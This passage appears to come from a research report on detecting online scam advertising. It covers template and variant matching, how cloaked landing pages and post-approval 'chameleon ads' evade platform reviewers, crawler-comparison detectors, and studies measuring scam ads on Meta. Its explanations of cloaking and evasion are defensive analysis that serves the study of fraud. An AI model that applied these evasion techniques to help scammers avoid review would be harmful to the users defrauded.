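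A platform can undo some of these mistakes by looking at the advertiser as a whole. In *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety*, Wallace, Dogra and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a summary of an advertiser's advertisements, website and targeting, and asked whether the advertiser was likely to break the rule on sexual content. In a small test, the model cleared 95% of the compliant advertisers, and 97% of those it cleared were compliant. Running it on every advertiser was too expensive for Google, so the team chose those whom the ordinary classifiers seemed to flag too often. A check like this could make a wider matching radius less harmful to established businesses, but it would have little information about a new one.

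### Looking for what the generator cannot change

A defender can compare only the parts that all the variants share, instead of accepting looser matches. To do this for spam templates, Pitsillidis and colleagues ran captured spam programs in an isolated environment and collected the messages the programs tried to send. Their software, Judo, first looked for stretches of text that occurred in every message. If the same few phrases kept recurring between those stretches, it treated them as a complete list. Otherwise, it allowed any characters of the right type. The resulting pattern could match messages the botnet had not sent yet.

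Judo needed only fifty messages to learn the patterns of almost all the Storm botnet's templates that contained a link. Short stock tips without links needed closer to 1,000, because they consisted almost entirely of phrases from long lists. A commercial filter on the researchers' university network caught only 7.5% of the spam from another botnet, Gheg, whose German drug advertisements hid their destination behind google.com links. Patterns that Judo learned from one computer infected with Gheg caught more than 96% of the spam sent by five others.

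Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to spun articles. Their program, DSpin, first compared articles using only the words missing from the spinning tool's dictionary. These words made up about 6% of an average article. Articles spun from the same source had a similarity of 75% to 98% on these words, compared with 28% for unrelated articles. Comparing four-word runs had barely separated the two groups. DSpin then compared the remaining words and their synonyms to catch pages that had matched by accident. The researchers read 396 articles from 198 of the resulting clusters and found no mismatched pairs.

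Zhang and colleagues expected the makers of spinning tools to respond by moving their dictionaries onto remote servers, in which case a defender could still spin some texts and see which words never changed. Pitsillidis and colleagues thought spammers might respond by shuffling their text in more complicated ways, but could not go very far without making it unreadable. That limit was reasonable to expect in 2010, but language models have since largely removed it.

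### Whether these ideas survive free rewriting

Judo's method does not work in its original form on freely rewritten texts, because they need not share any fixed wording. In the Telegram experiment, a detector for identical posts found every copy-and-paste campaign but did no better than chance once the language model had reworded each post.

Word overlap worked better, at least when the invented stories contained names. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how often a detector ranked a campaign channel above a real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The word-overlap detector scored between 0.86 and 0.93 for most reworded campaigns about named organisations, and between 0.74 and 0.80 for vague stories without distinctive names. Names gave the detector something to match, like the words that spinning tools left unchanged, because a writer who wants to promote or attack something usually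 has to name it.

Ruellan also ended up relying on names. After sorting the lures by brand, the system looked for words that were unrelated to the words around them, such as "Solara" in lures that offered cheating software for Roblox. It correctly identified 17 of 25 Roblox campaigns and 15 of 18 for Grand Theft Auto, and only one of the 35 groups it produced mixed two campaigns. Every campaign it missed entirely had fewer than 25 infections. A scammer who keeps inventing new names could make one large campaign look like many small ones. In the investment scheme, the trading site's name is easy to replace, but the famous banker is harder to replace because there are only so many people whom victims already trust.

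When there are no names to match, embeddings can still work if the campaign is active enough. With four campaign posts per channel each day, the embedding detector ranked practically every campaign channel above the real ones, even when half the campaign channels posted in Russian and half in English. With one vague post a day, the ten most suspicious channels included on average no more than one from the campaign. In both cases, the detector had many posts from each channel to compare. A platform judging one new advertisement has less evidence, unless it can connect the advertisement to others through its account or domain.

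Matching by meaning may also become harder as honest advertisers use more AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated version of Telegram in which a language model wrote the ordinary channels as well. By the detector's own measure, those channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones. The detector did little better than guessing and flagged more than half of the ordinary channels. The simulation exaggerates the problem, because a single model wrote everything in response to the same news and the campaign channels hid their messages among more ordinary posts than before. But if many honest advertisers draft their text with the same few tools, their advertisements will probably become more alike, and the same radius will include more of them.

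## Cloaking, or showing the reviewer one page and the user another

The matching methods described so far work only on what the platform receives, and the operator of a cloaked landing page sends the platform's crawler a harmless page.

*Ad fraud on large online platforms* (2024), by Poland's national computer security response team, CERT Polska, describes a case of cloaking. The team followed links from scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. A visit that seemed to come from an analyst or a bot led to a plain page for a supposed team of business coaches. The same link, opened with a typical browser from a more ordinary internet address, led to the scam.

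### Where and when the switch happens

In server-side cloaking, the operator's server checks information in each page request, such as the visitor's internet address and browser name, for signs of a reviewer, then chooses which page to send. CERT Polska found that scam sites automatically turned away known addresses belonging to Facebook, Google, the Polish financial regulator and CERT Polska's own parent institute. A blocked crawler receives neither the scam page nor the program that withheld it, so an outside researcher can only infer the cloaking by visiting again under a different identity.

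In browser-side cloaking, the server sends everyone the same code, which runs in the visitor's browser and determines what to display. The code may wait for an action that a crawler would not perform, or look for settings typical of automated browsers. This lets the operator react to behaviour that a server would never record, but it also gives every crawler a copy of the code, and analysts can reverse-engineer it.

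Other operators hide nothing during review but change the advertisement after it is approved. *The Hidden Game* (2025), by the Canadian research group Social Media Lab, calls these "chameleon ads". For example, an operator submits an advertisement for running shoes, waits for approval, and then replaces the picture, text or link. The operator may later restore the original so that a moderator who follows up a complaint finds nothing wrong.

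One such advertisement appeared on Meta's platforms shortly before Canada's 2025 election. It had six versions, four with running shoes and two with well-known Canadian politicians. Meta's ad library had listed it as active since 14 March, but it had run for a total of only 22 hours, in scattered bursts. Social Media Lab infers from this pattern that the pictures were swapped, but does not explain how the new ones avoided a second review or estimate how common the practice is. An estimate would be hard to produce because Meta often deletes the whole Facebook page when it removes a scam campaign and does not archive ordinary commercial advertisements, which left the group with only its own screenshots as lasting evidence.

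Meta hosts the advertisement, so it could in principle stop this kind of swap by reviewing every change. But if an operator leaves the link alone and changes the page behind it, the platform has no edit to review.

### Why operators combine cloaking with variants

Cloaking hides the violation from reviewers, and variants replace the pages the platform still catches. Suppose a detector catches 82% of cloaked pages, as one described below did in a test. An operator with a single page has an 18% chance of keeping it. With ten pages, the chance that at least one survives is about 86%, by the same rough calculation used earlier for a hundred variants.

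Cloaking also makes it easier to write variants. Without it, the advertisement for the fake investment scheme may have to include the promise of implausible returns. If the landing page is hidden from reviewers, the advertisement only has to get a click, and a picture of the banker with a vague headline may be enough. The operator can then vary the advertisement much more freely because the sales pitch is on the landing page.

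The combination also hinders investigators. CERT Polska often looked up a scam advertisement in Meta's ad library and found completely different content, because the advertisement had several versions and the library did not show the one that users had seen. New versions sometimes took up to 24 hours to appear there, although users were already seeing them. Much of the damage may be done by then. According to statistics cited by CERT Polska, more than half of the victims of a phishing campaign hand over their data within the first hour, and the average campaign lasts 21 hours from the first victim to the last.

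Between January and November 2024, CERT Polska reported 122 fraudulent advertisements to Meta from an ordinary user's account. Meta removed 10, declined to remove 106 and did not respond about the other 6. CERT Polska blames careless handling of reports. Cloaking may also have contributed, since a moderator who opened the links from Meta's network might have seen only coaching pages.

### How often search results and advertisements cloak

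A researcher must visit a page at least twice, posing as different visitors, to find out whether it is cloaked. Wang, Savage and Voelker (2011), in *Cloak and Dagger*, did this for search results from March to August 2011. Their program, Dagger, collected the top 100 results on Google, Yahoo and Bing for two sets of searches, one based on whatever was popular at the time and the other made up of 230 fixed phrases about medicines. It opened each result once as a user who had clicked on it and once disguised as Google's crawler, and processed more than 47 million results in all.

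Dagger discarded the nearly 90% of pages that were almost identical on both visits. It then discarded pages that matched the excerpt in the search results, since the search engine had evidently received the same content as the user. Finally, it compared the structure of the two versions of each remaining page, which changes less often than the text, and labelled the page as cloaked if they still differed. The researchers checked 317 of the cloaked Google results by hand and judged 29 harmless because those sites showed the crawler different content without any intent to deceive.

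For popular searches, the cloaked share of Google's results peaked at 2.2% on 12 April. For medicine searches, the cloaked share averaged 9.4% on Google, 7.7% on Yahoo and 4.0% on Bing. Rates also varied widely among the medicine searches, so a cloaking rate is hard to interpret without the list of searches used to measure it. On Google, 61% of the results for "viagra 50mg canada" were cloaked, compared with 7% for the median phrase.

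Wang and colleagues also measured how long cloaked results lasted. Nearly 40% of those for popular searches had left Google's top 100 within a day, twice the rate for search results in general, but over 80% of the pages were still cloaking a week later. The researchers concluded that cloaking would be profitable as long as about 12 hours of visitors earned more than it cost to get the page into the results.

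An advertiser has to pay for visitors but does not have to wait for a search engine to rank a page. In *Cloak of Visibility*, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues (2016), most of whom worked at Google, tested 115,071 search results for luxury brands and 20,506 advertisements for weight-loss products and popular mobile apps. Of these, 11.7% of the search results and 4.9% of the advertisements cloaked against Google's crawler.

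The researchers suggest that cloaking was rarer among the advertisements because advertising costs money. That is plausible, but the two samples covered different products, which could also explain the difference. The 4.9% figure does not measure how common cloaking was across all Google advertisements, because the team deliberately chose subjects that attract scammers. It does not measure the share that Google failed to catch either, because the researchers did not track whether Google later removed the advertisements. The figure is also about a decade old.

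### Cloaking as a product

Before building their detector, Invernizzi and colleagues obtained ten cloaking products from sellers on underground forums, ranging from simple blog add-ons to customised web servers. Prices ran from $167 to $13,188. An operator can use the cheaper products without knowing how to build cloaking, but the researchers think that price and the skill required limit who can use some of the others. The products largely checked for the same few signs of a crawler, perhaps because their makers copied one another. A defender's crawler that gets past one product may therefore get past several.

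Nearly all the products could also generate text automatically, either on their own or through add-ons such as article spinners. They used this text for the harmless page, which needed the right search terms to rank well. A cloaking operation may therefore produce variants of both the page meant to persuade users and the harmless page shown to the crawler.

### How often phishing sites cloak

Phishing sites imitate a bank, an employer or another trusted organisation to steal passwords and card details. Studies of them report much higher rates of cloaking, but these studies start with material already known to be criminal. The 4.9% comes from a sample that also included honest advertisers, so the figures are not directly comparable.

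The largest of these studies, *CrawlPhish* (Zhang, Oest and colleagues, 2021; not the Zhang who studied article spinning), covers only browser-side cloaking. The researchers collected 112,005 phishing sites that people or security systems had already reported. Their program ran each site's code along every path it could find, even if the conditions for that path were not met. If the code was supposed to reveal the login form only after a click, the program revealed it without one. It then compared screenshots to see whether the site had been hiding anything.

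It found browser-side cloaking on 35,067 of the sites, or 31.3%. In a check against 4,000 hand-labelled sites, it wrongly flagged 1.45% of the uncloaked sites and missed 1.75% of the cloaked ones, so the count is probably about right for this sample. The share rose from 23.32% in 2018 to 33.70% in 2019. Some of that increase may come from a change in targets. LinkedIn was the target of 38% of the cloaked sites in 2018, while Apple was the most common target in 2019, at 22%. The total leaves out server-side cloaking, and the sample doesn't include sites whose servers turned the crawler away.

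Zhang, Oest and colleagues tested browser-side cloaking with 150 imitation PayPal sites that revealed their content only after the visitor took some action. They reported all the sites to Google, PayPal and other organisations that collect phishing reports. A week later, Chrome and Opera had blocked none. Microsoft Edge had blocked 21, but only because it mistook their scrambled code for malware, without discovering what the code was hiding.

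Cloaking that makes a page harder for crawlers to reach can also keep out the people its operator wants to attract. In a separate test that used harmless text instead of a phishing page, nearly everyone got past two of the methods, but only 43% of the 879 participants got past the third.

Many criminals build their sites from phishing kits, packages of ready-made pages and code. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 46.1% blocked lists of internet addresses belonging to security companies, search engines, universities and the like, while 21.8% had no means of evasion. The evasion files were identical in 126 kits, so much of this code is copied.

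An earlier count was far higher. *PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) cites a 2022 study that found cloaking in 96.52% of 2,933 kits. The two studies may have collected different kinds of kit or defined cloaking differently. In any case, the share of kits with cloaking is not the share of sites with it, since criminals may use one kit thousands of times and another never.

*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, is a study from the French engineering school EURECOM, the travel technology company Amadeus and a Saudi university. It examines emails that passed every security filter at five companies and that employees then reported. Between January and October 2024, experts confirmed 5,181 of these emails as malicious. About half contained no link or other web content, and 1,551 led to a working fake login page.

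The researchers counted 1,267 messages that tried to harvest passwords, and 943 of them (74.4%) linked to a page behind a free commercial service that tests whether a visitor is a bot. Honest websites use the same service, so a crawler that fails the test has little evidence that the page is malicious. Zhang and Oest's team had found simpler checks on visitors' browsers in 2018 and 2019, which suggests that criminals have moved to better tools.

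The 74.4% describes the emails that got through, though, and cloaking is one of the things that help an email get through. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 phishing emails use a bot check. If the filters stop 98% of the unprotected emails and 70% of the protected ones, 16 unprotected and 60 protected emails reach employees. Among those that arrive, 79% use a bot check, even though only 20% of the original thousand did. (These numbers are invented, but the real sample went through the same kind of selection.)

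### Comparing what different visitors receive

The usual way to detect cloaking is to fetch a page as several kinds of visitor and measure the differences. Invernizzi and colleagues used 11 kinds, including a simple crawler, a desktop browser and a phone. Some visited from Google's own network and others from data centres, a home connection or a mobile network. Each visited every page three times, for a total of 33 visits per page.

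Their program then compared the results in pairs. It compared the text using short codes similar to the perceptual hashes used for pictures. It used Jaccard similarity, the measure of overlap explained earlier, for the embedded images and page structure. It also compared the addresses each page contacted, the topics it covered, and the screenshots, pixel by pixel. No single measure was enough. Following redirects, for example, would have missed many of the cloaked advertisements, because about 61% of them changed the page's content without sending the visitor elsewhere.

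Honest pages also differ from one visitor to the next. A shop shows local prices, a newspaper rearranges itself for a phone, and almost any page may carry new advertisements a minute later. The program used the repeated visits to estimate how much a page changes by itself, and calculated

(difference between two kinds of visitor) ÷ (difference between repeated visits by one kind).

Suppose a newspaper's front page differs by 30% between a crawler and a user, and by 25% between two visits by the same user. The ratio is 1.2, so ordinary changes between visits could account for most of the difference. If the fake investment site differs by 90% between the crawler and the user but by only 3% between repeated visits, the ratio is 30, which suggests cloaking. Comparing topics helps when a legitimate site also has a high ratio, for example because its phone and desktop versions look different. Both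 versions of a newspaper report the same news, whereas the business coaching page the fake site shows the crawler has little in common with the promise of 10% a week it shows users.

The researchers trained a classifier to judge how large a difference indicated cloaking, using 75,079 popular websites that they assumed to be honest and 19,867 online shops already suspected of cloaking to sell counterfeit luxury goods. It classified 95.5% of the pages correctly, compared with 79% for a program that approved everything. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the honest sites and missed 18% of the cloaked ones. Both error rates are probably overestimates, since some of the "honest" sites carried cloaked advertisements and some of the "cloaked" shops had closed or did not cloak.

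If the same error rates applied to the sample of advertisements, about one in six of those flagged would have been a false alarm. The detector would have missed roughly as many cloaked advertisements as it wrongly flagged, so the estimate of 4.9% would still be about right. False alarms matter much more if a platform checks every advertiser. If one landing page in a thousand is cloaked, then among a million pages the detector would catch 820 of the 1,000 cloaked ones and wrongly flag nearly 9,000 others. A platform could use the detector to choose pages for closer review, perhaps starting with products that attract fraud, but its flags alone would not justify suspending advertisers.

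Training on labeled examples also made detection much more accurate. A program that grouped the pages without labels wrongly flagged 9.7% of the honest sites and missed 38.9% of the cloaked ones. A platform that trains on labeled examples therefore needs to keep collecting new ones as operators change their methods.

### What crawlers cannot reach

Comparison takes far more work than a single visit. Invernizzi and colleagues found that they could drop some of their 33 visits with little harm, but further cuts doubled the share of cloaked pages they missed. Running all the code on a page is also slow. CrawlPhish took about 30 seconds per site, so a platform checking a million landing pages a day this way would need about 350 machines running around the clock, if each handled one page at a time.

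Reviewers can save effort by guessing which visitors the operator wants. PhishParrot, a system by Nakano and colleagues, first makes a simple visit and looks up similar sites in its records. It then gives a language model up to ten examples, split evenly between visits that reached a phishing page and visits that failed. The model uses these to suggest a country, a type of network and a browser for the next attempt.

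In March 2025 the researchers tried this on 32,487 suspicious addresses. They compared PhishParrot with a standard crawler in an American data centre and with one that posed as a randomly chosen user, and passed what each crawler retrieved to three existing phishing detectors. The table shows how many addresses each combination of crawler and detector classified correctly.

| What the detector examines | Standard crawler | Random user | PhishParrot |
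|---|---|---|---|
| Page code and screenshot, read by a language model | 58.9% | 64.4% | 92.7% |
| Screenshot alone | 50.8% | 52.4% | 84.7% |
| Web address and page code | 54.6% | 54.4% | 86.7% |

Just over half of the addresses were not phishing sites, so a detector that labelled every address harmless would have been right 52.9% of the time. With the standard crawler, the detectors did hardly better than that. Making the crawler look like a random user did not help much, because it had to resemble the users a phishing site was targeting. PhishParrot's fastest version took about 17 seconds per address, and the language model cost a fifth of a cent per address.

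Cloaking probably explains only part of the improvement. With the standard crawler, the detectors flagged about half of the harmless sites as phishing, compared with 10% to 17% with PhishParrot. Harmless sites have no scam to hide, so the standard crawler must have had some other problem. PhishParrot's choices might not suit advertising in other countries, because the addresses came from public reports of phishing and it chose a Japanese home connection more than half the time.

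An advertising platform has better information, because the advertiser has already told it which countries, ages or devices to target, and it could send a crawler that fits that description. The operator of the fake investment scheme also has to show the scam page to strangers, because nobody knows in advance who will click. A criminal who sends emails can limit the page to chosen recipients. In 151 of the messages that Boulila and colleagues studied, the page first checked whether the link belonged to someone on the criminal's list. Crawlers without a valid link would all see a harmless page, however convincingly they posed as users, so comparing what they saw would reveal no difference.

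Timing causes both false alarms and missed cloaking. A legitimate page may change between two visits, which was one of the main sources of false alarms for Invernizzi's team. A cloaked page may show harmless content until the review is over, or switch back to it before the next review. Repeated checks help, but checking every page daily for a month takes 30 times as much work as checking it once.

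Outside researchers may not know which page to visit. Meta's data may list the domain displayed in an advertisement instead of the one where users end up, according to *The Scam Ad Machine Part II*, an analysis by the security company Gen Digital. CERT Polska saw advertisements that displayed the address of a well-known Polish news site but led elsewhere.

The survey *From Past to Present* (2025) concluded that most phishing detectors still could not deal effectively with cloaking, even though their models had improved. If no crawler can reach the hidden page, a defender can still examine the domain and the server, as *PhishLumos* (2025) does, or treat the site's refusal to show the page as a warning sign.

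### Checking the page in the user's browser

A scammer can turn away every crawler but has to show the scam to the victim. Invernizzi and colleagues therefore proposed that the victim's browser compare the page it receives with the one the crawler saw. They described two versions but did not build or test either.

In the first, the platform attaches a short summary of the page its crawler saw to the link in the advertisement. When a user clicks, the browser summarises the page that loads, compares the two summaries, and displays a warning if they differ too much. Someone who clicked on the fake investment advertisement would learn that the reviewer had seen a page about business coaching. The platform would no longer need dozens of disguises for its crawler, because each user's browser would check the page that the user actually receives.

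The comparison happens on the user's device, so the platform does not have to learn what the user saw. In the researchers' design, only users who opted in would report pages, and they would report only suspicious ones. But the warnings could be wrong whenever the crawler's copy was out of date. A news site might trigger false warnings all day unless the browser tolerated larger differences there, and a scammer could try to keep the deception within that tolerance. This would still limit what the scammer could show, and a less blatant page would presumably fool fewer people.

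In the second version, the browser sends a summary of the page to the platform without the user's name. If the summary does not match the crawler's copy, the platform visits the page again to rule out an ordinary update. If the mismatch remains, the platform can withdraw the advertisement for everyone. This avoids many false warnings, but it requires the platform to collect information about what people see. The platform already knows that the user clicked, but not what was on the page. A logged-in user might have been viewing a private account, so the summary must not reveal personal content.

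A dishonest advertiser could also send false summaries to get a competitor's advertisements removed. The researchers suggest limiting the number of reports from each user and going by the majority. That should work for a page with thousands of visitors, but it works less well for pages that few people visit. An operator who spreads one campaign over hundreds of landing pages may leave each with only a handful of visitors to outvote a false report or confirm a true one.

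The idea is older than this proposal. In 2011 Wang and colleagues noted that Google had a patent on using people's browsers to detect cloaking, but they had seen no evidence that Google used it.

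## What studies of malicious ad campaigns have measured

Researchers outside the platforms rarely see what arrives in a user's browser, but they can search an *ad library*, a public database of the ads a platform has run. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to maintain one and keep each ad in it for at least a year. Most outside estimates of the number and turnover of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram come from Meta's library.

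### Eight fraud schemes in Austria

The most detailed of these studies, *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms* (Auer, Müller-Naendrup and Trell, 2025), counted fraudulent and misleading advertisements that users saw between September and November 2025. KommAustria, the Austrian regulator responsible for the Act, commissioned it from the Austrian Institute for Applied Telecommunications (ÖIAT). The study came out in June 2026, according to MLex's *Scam ads on Meta platforms pose systemic risk, Austrian regulatory study says* (2026).

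Nobody outside Meta has a complete list of its advertisements to sample from, so the researchers searched the library by phrase. They started with wording from fraud reports that consumers had sent to Watchlist Internet, a warning site run by ÖIAT. They then identified who had placed the fraudulent advertisements they found and looked for more phrases in those advertisers' other advertisements, stopping when new searches added nothing. A program collected everything that matched the final list of just under 100 phrases and names, and the researchers removed legitimate companies from the results by hand.

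The schemes range from outright crime to business practices that are dishonest but may be legal. Investment and loan frauds take deposits or advance fees and give nothing back. Job frauds recruit people to move criminals' money or get them to hand over personal data. Fake shops imitate brands such as Birkenstock, while "ghost stores" pose as family boutiques in Vienna or Graz that are closing after decades in business. Subscription traps offer a cheap IQ test and hide the recurring fee. The remaining schemes promote fake or unlicensed casinos and dietary supplements that well-known doctors seem to endorse.

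| Scheme | Advertisements | Already removed by Meta | EU accounts reached per advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 448,699 | 82% | 1,383 |
| Investment fraud | 83,216 | 78.2% | 1,522 |
| Fake shops | 28,276 | 41.6% | 2,332 |
| Dietary supplements | 27,171 | 52% | 1,981 |
| Job fraud | 18,140 | 78% | 952 |
| Subscription traps | 17,779 | 4.5% | 5,760 |
| Ghost stores | 9,955 | 26.9% | 2,150 |
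| Loan fraud | 805 | 11.8% | 293 |
| All | 634,041 | 62.4% | 1,590 |

(The last column divides the reach that Auer and colleagues report by the number of advertisements.)

Most of the total of 634,041 advertisements is an estimate. Gambling advertisements were so numerous that a full search would have exceeded Meta's limit on queries. The researchers therefore searched only one week for "Chicken Road", the name of a gambling game, and multiplied the gambling figures by 13 to cover the three months. If that week was unusually busy, the total is too high. The published counts for the ten largest gambling advertisers are all exact multiples of 12, so the multiplier may not have been the same throughout. The researchers probably collected about 220,000 advertisements.

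The advertisements' reach in Austria, a country of about nine million people, totalled 123 million accounts. This total counts an account once for each advertisement it saw, so it cannot be used to work out how many Austrians saw at least one.

### Removal, lifetimes and replacement

Meta had already removed 62.4% of the advertisements when the researchers collected them. That percentage fits the roughly 220,000 advertisements they collected. Applying each scheme's removal rate to the larger extrapolated total gives about 75%, because gambling makes up a larger share of that total.

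Neither percentage measures Meta's recall, because the researchers counted only advertisements that someone had seen. This leaves out any that Meta blocked during its first review, and the count also misses scams that used none of the phrases. The removal rate counts an advertisement as removed whether Meta took it down within an hour or only after it had finished its run.

Most of the advertisements ran for between a few hours and a few days, and in some schemes more than two thirds ran for less than a day. Auer and colleagues assume that operators keep the runs short to stay ahead of review. They may well do so, but removal also shortens an advertisement's life, and the figures do not separate the two causes. There is some evidence that removal matters. Meta took down hardly any of the advertisements for subscription traps, which ran for a long time and each reached nearly four times as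 many accounts as the average investment advertisement.

New advertisements with similar content appeared throughout the three months, but the researchers did not calculate a replacement rate. In a policy paper, ÖIAT reports two counts for a scam that offered Swarovski binoculars at a steep discount. It first found nearly 3,000 advertisements leading to 41 fake shops. By September 2025 there were more than 5,100 advertisements, even though Meta had removed some. In another search, 1,567 advertisements that misused the Birkenstock name led to 59 shops, or about 27 advertisements per shop.

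Meta often did more than remove individual advertisements. According to the library, Meta had disabled the account or page behind 46.9% of all advertisements in the Austrian sample, while 16.2% had content that broke the rules. Yet the researchers later saw new advertisements from supposedly disabled pages, under the same identification number. Meta may have reinstated some of these pages after an appeal, but the library contains no explanation.

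Among the scam advertisements that Meta had not removed, 87% of those for investments and 58% of those for jobs led to a Facebook Messenger chat instead of a web page, so a crawler had no landing page to fetch. These shares could be lower among all scam advertisements if Meta finds it easier to catch the ones with a landing page.

### Offenders that Meta already knew

An audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, covers only ads for "nudifiers", apps that use AI to turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found 11,336 of these ads on Meta's platforms between February and the start of September. Meta eventually removed 85.7% and took no action against the other 1,616.

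Indicator had previously reported on many of the sellers and given their details to Meta. Of the 11,336 advertisements, 5,909 (52%) promoted a domain or publisher from that earlier reporting. A platform can check an advertisement's destination against a list of known domains with very little effort, and the check works even if the text has been rewritten. The audit cannot measure how often Meta blocked advertisements this way, because any blocked before anyone saw them would not have been in the sample. The 5,909 may be advertisements that a working filter missed, or Meta may have had no such filter.

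For *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads* (October 2025), the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, looked for scammers among the biggest spenders in Meta's political advertising category. Meta's ad library keeps advertisements in this category for seven years and publishes what each advertiser spent. Advertisers must show identification and give an American postal address. The researchers downloaded lists of the top spenders over four periods, from a single day to 90 days, all ending on or about 1 July 2025. They examined the advertisers on the first 15 pages of each list and counted one as a scammer if it met at least two of five criteria. These included offering a government benefit that fact-checkers had identified as fake and using tactics that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, lists as signs of a scam.

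They found 63 such advertisers, which had run more than 150,600 political ads and spent $49 million over their lifetimes, or about $325 per ad. Meta had disabled 35 of the accounts, six of them only after they had spent over $1 million each. Thirty advertisers were still active at the end of September.

All 63 advertisers had previously had advertisements removed, which is less surprising given that one of the five criteria was a removal for deceptive practices. The researchers also looked only at big spenders, so they excluded scammers whom Meta caught before they spent much. The sample therefore cannot show how often Meta catches scammers early, but it shows that some could keep buying advertisements after repeated violations.

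Some advertisers reran the same ad without changing it. An account called Senior Health Daily USA ran one video 59 times, about a fictitious spending card for people on Medicare. Meta removed more than three quarters of the copies, and a new batch ran in August. Another advertiser ran a picture of Elon Musk with the same alarming text about pensions ten times, and Meta removed nine of those ads.

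A spam network on Threads, Meta's text-based app, changed its material only slightly. Engadget's *Threads' ubiquitous Mr Beast spam is part of a massive crypto scam*, published in July 2026, describes accounts that reply to popular posts with a nonsensical phrase and a blurry screenshot of a fake newspaper article about the YouTube star MrBeast giving away money. Engadget found dozens of these accounts. Some were new, and others seemed to be ordinary users' hacked accounts. Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox, connected them to a network of more than 10,000 fake cryptocurrency casinos.

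The screenshots had been circulating for over a year, with changes such as a CNN page replacing one from *The Times*. A handful of accounts collected nearly a million views in 30 days. The number of websites is a poor measure of the number of victims, since many of the casinos had very little traffic. The posts were ordinary replies, so no ad library recorded them, and Engadget's count depends on what its reporter and Edwards happened to find.

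### One advertisement in three, or one view in 35

The largest sample comes from Gen Digital, which sells consumer security software and so benefits commercially when people worry about scams. For *The Scam Ad Machine*, Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues (2026) collected 14.57 million advertisements with English text that Meta had shown in the EU and the United Kingdom over 23 days. They counted an advertisement as a scam if it pointed to websites that Gen associated with fraudulent shops, phishing, malware or other consumer threats. By that definition, 4.51 million (30.99%) were scams.

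The 4.51 million scam advertisements made up about a third of all advertisements but received 304 million of 10.76 billion views, or 2.8%. Scam advertisements averaged 67 views each, compared with about 1,040 for all others. An operator who floods the platform with disposable variants would produce this pattern, but so would a platform that stops scam advertisements early.

The share also depends heavily on how Gen classified a few advertisers. Ten advertisers placed 2.53 million of the scam advertisements, an average of about 250,000 each in just over three weeks. If Gen misjudged one advertiser of that size, the share would change by 1.7 percentage points. Without the ten, it would be about one in six. Corrons and colleagues do not give an error rate for their classification. They included only English text, so the result does not apply to all advertising on Meta.

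The Austrian average of 1,590 accounts per scam advertisement is more than 20 times Gen's average of 67 views, even though both teams used the same library. Differences in language and period explain some of the gap, and a phrase search may turn up advertisements that ran for longer. The averages are still hard to reconcile, so neither is safe to use as the typical audience of a scam advertisement.

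### What the libraries leave out

Auer and colleagues found nearly 2,300 advertisements for Elle Weber, a ghost store. A later search found none, although the law requires Meta to keep them for a year. Other advertisements were in Meta's ad library but did not appear in searches for their own text. A search for the headline of one about the Austrian property tycoon René Benko returned nothing, but the team found it by looking up the account that placed it. Because such searches failed, they dropped several celebrities from their list of search phrases. The library also sometimes displayed only one of an advertisement's several versions, and CERT Polska had the same problem. These gaps make the researchers' count too low.

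Meta has also cleaned up ad library search results that it expected regulators to look at. The practice began in Japan, according to a Reuters report based on internal Meta documents (Carrier Management, 2025). Staff identified the celebrity names and other terms that Japanese users searched for most in the library, repeated those searches, and deleted fraudulent-looking advertisements from both the library and the platforms. This removed real scams, but it also made the results look cleaner than Meta's platforms were. The stated aim in the documents was to manage "prevalence perception". According to Auer and colleagues, Meta later extended the practice to Europe and the United States. Meta told Reuters that fewer scam advertisements in the library also meant fewer on the platform.

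If Meta did this with any of the phrases in the Austrian study, the count is too low. Meta would also appear to remove a larger share of scams than it does elsewhere if the deleted advertisements stayed in the library with a notice, or a smaller share if they disappeared from it.

Records of political advertising are incomplete because they rely largely on advertisers to declare their ads as political. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) cites an estimate that Meta fails to detect 92.3% of undeclared political ads. A scammer who promotes a fake stimulus cheque without declaring the ad as political would therefore usually be missing from the Tech Transparency Project's lists. The $49 million is what 63 conspicuous advertisers spent, and there is no sound way to extrapolate from it to the whole platform.

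The studies also define fraud differently. Auer and colleagues deliberately included misleading offers that may not be crimes. The Tech Transparency Project counted sellers who advertise "free" hats and tumblers but sign customers up for a monthly charge. Counting only outright theft would produce smaller numbers from the same advertisements.

### Generated variants or old templates

None of these studies measured how many of the advertisements were AI-generated, though several found AI-made material. Auer and colleagues closely examined ten advertisements from each scheme and found deepfake videos of a well-known financial commentator, invented doctors and pictures of boutiques that do not exist. They chose these 80 advertisements because they were common and widely seen, so the sample cannot show what percentage of all the advertisements used AI. The Tech Transparency Project found deepfakes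 of Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and others. But an operator who runs one deepfake 40 times is using AI to persuade people, not to produce variants. The nudifier audit concerns AI only because the advertised product uses it.

Evidence of reuse is much easier to find. In the Austrian sample, the phrase "Lidl Discount" accounted for 86.4% of the fake-shop advertisements and "no experience needed" for 89% of the job advertisements. The Irish Times' *Facebook, Google ‘profited from adverts for illegal medicines’, report claims* (2026) covers a non-profit's study of 350,549 Facebook advertisements. One set of 97 German advertisements in that study used the same words to promise that diabetes would disappear.

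The security company Bitdefender's *Global Scam Machines* traces one script through 16 countries. In it, a journalist confronts a banker or finance minister on live television, who tears off the microphone and storms out. The British version features the governor of the Bank of England, and the Swiss version features the head of UBS. Bitdefender analysed 310 campaigns from February and March 2026 and recorded more than 26,000 sightings of their advertisements. Some campaign names contained the Russian or Ukrainian word for "copy", a suffix that marks a duplicated campaign, so at least some of the variation came from a person duplicating an old campaign and perhaps editing the names. The campaigns used more than 15 languages, so a language model may have translated the advertisements, but Bitdefender does not establish that.

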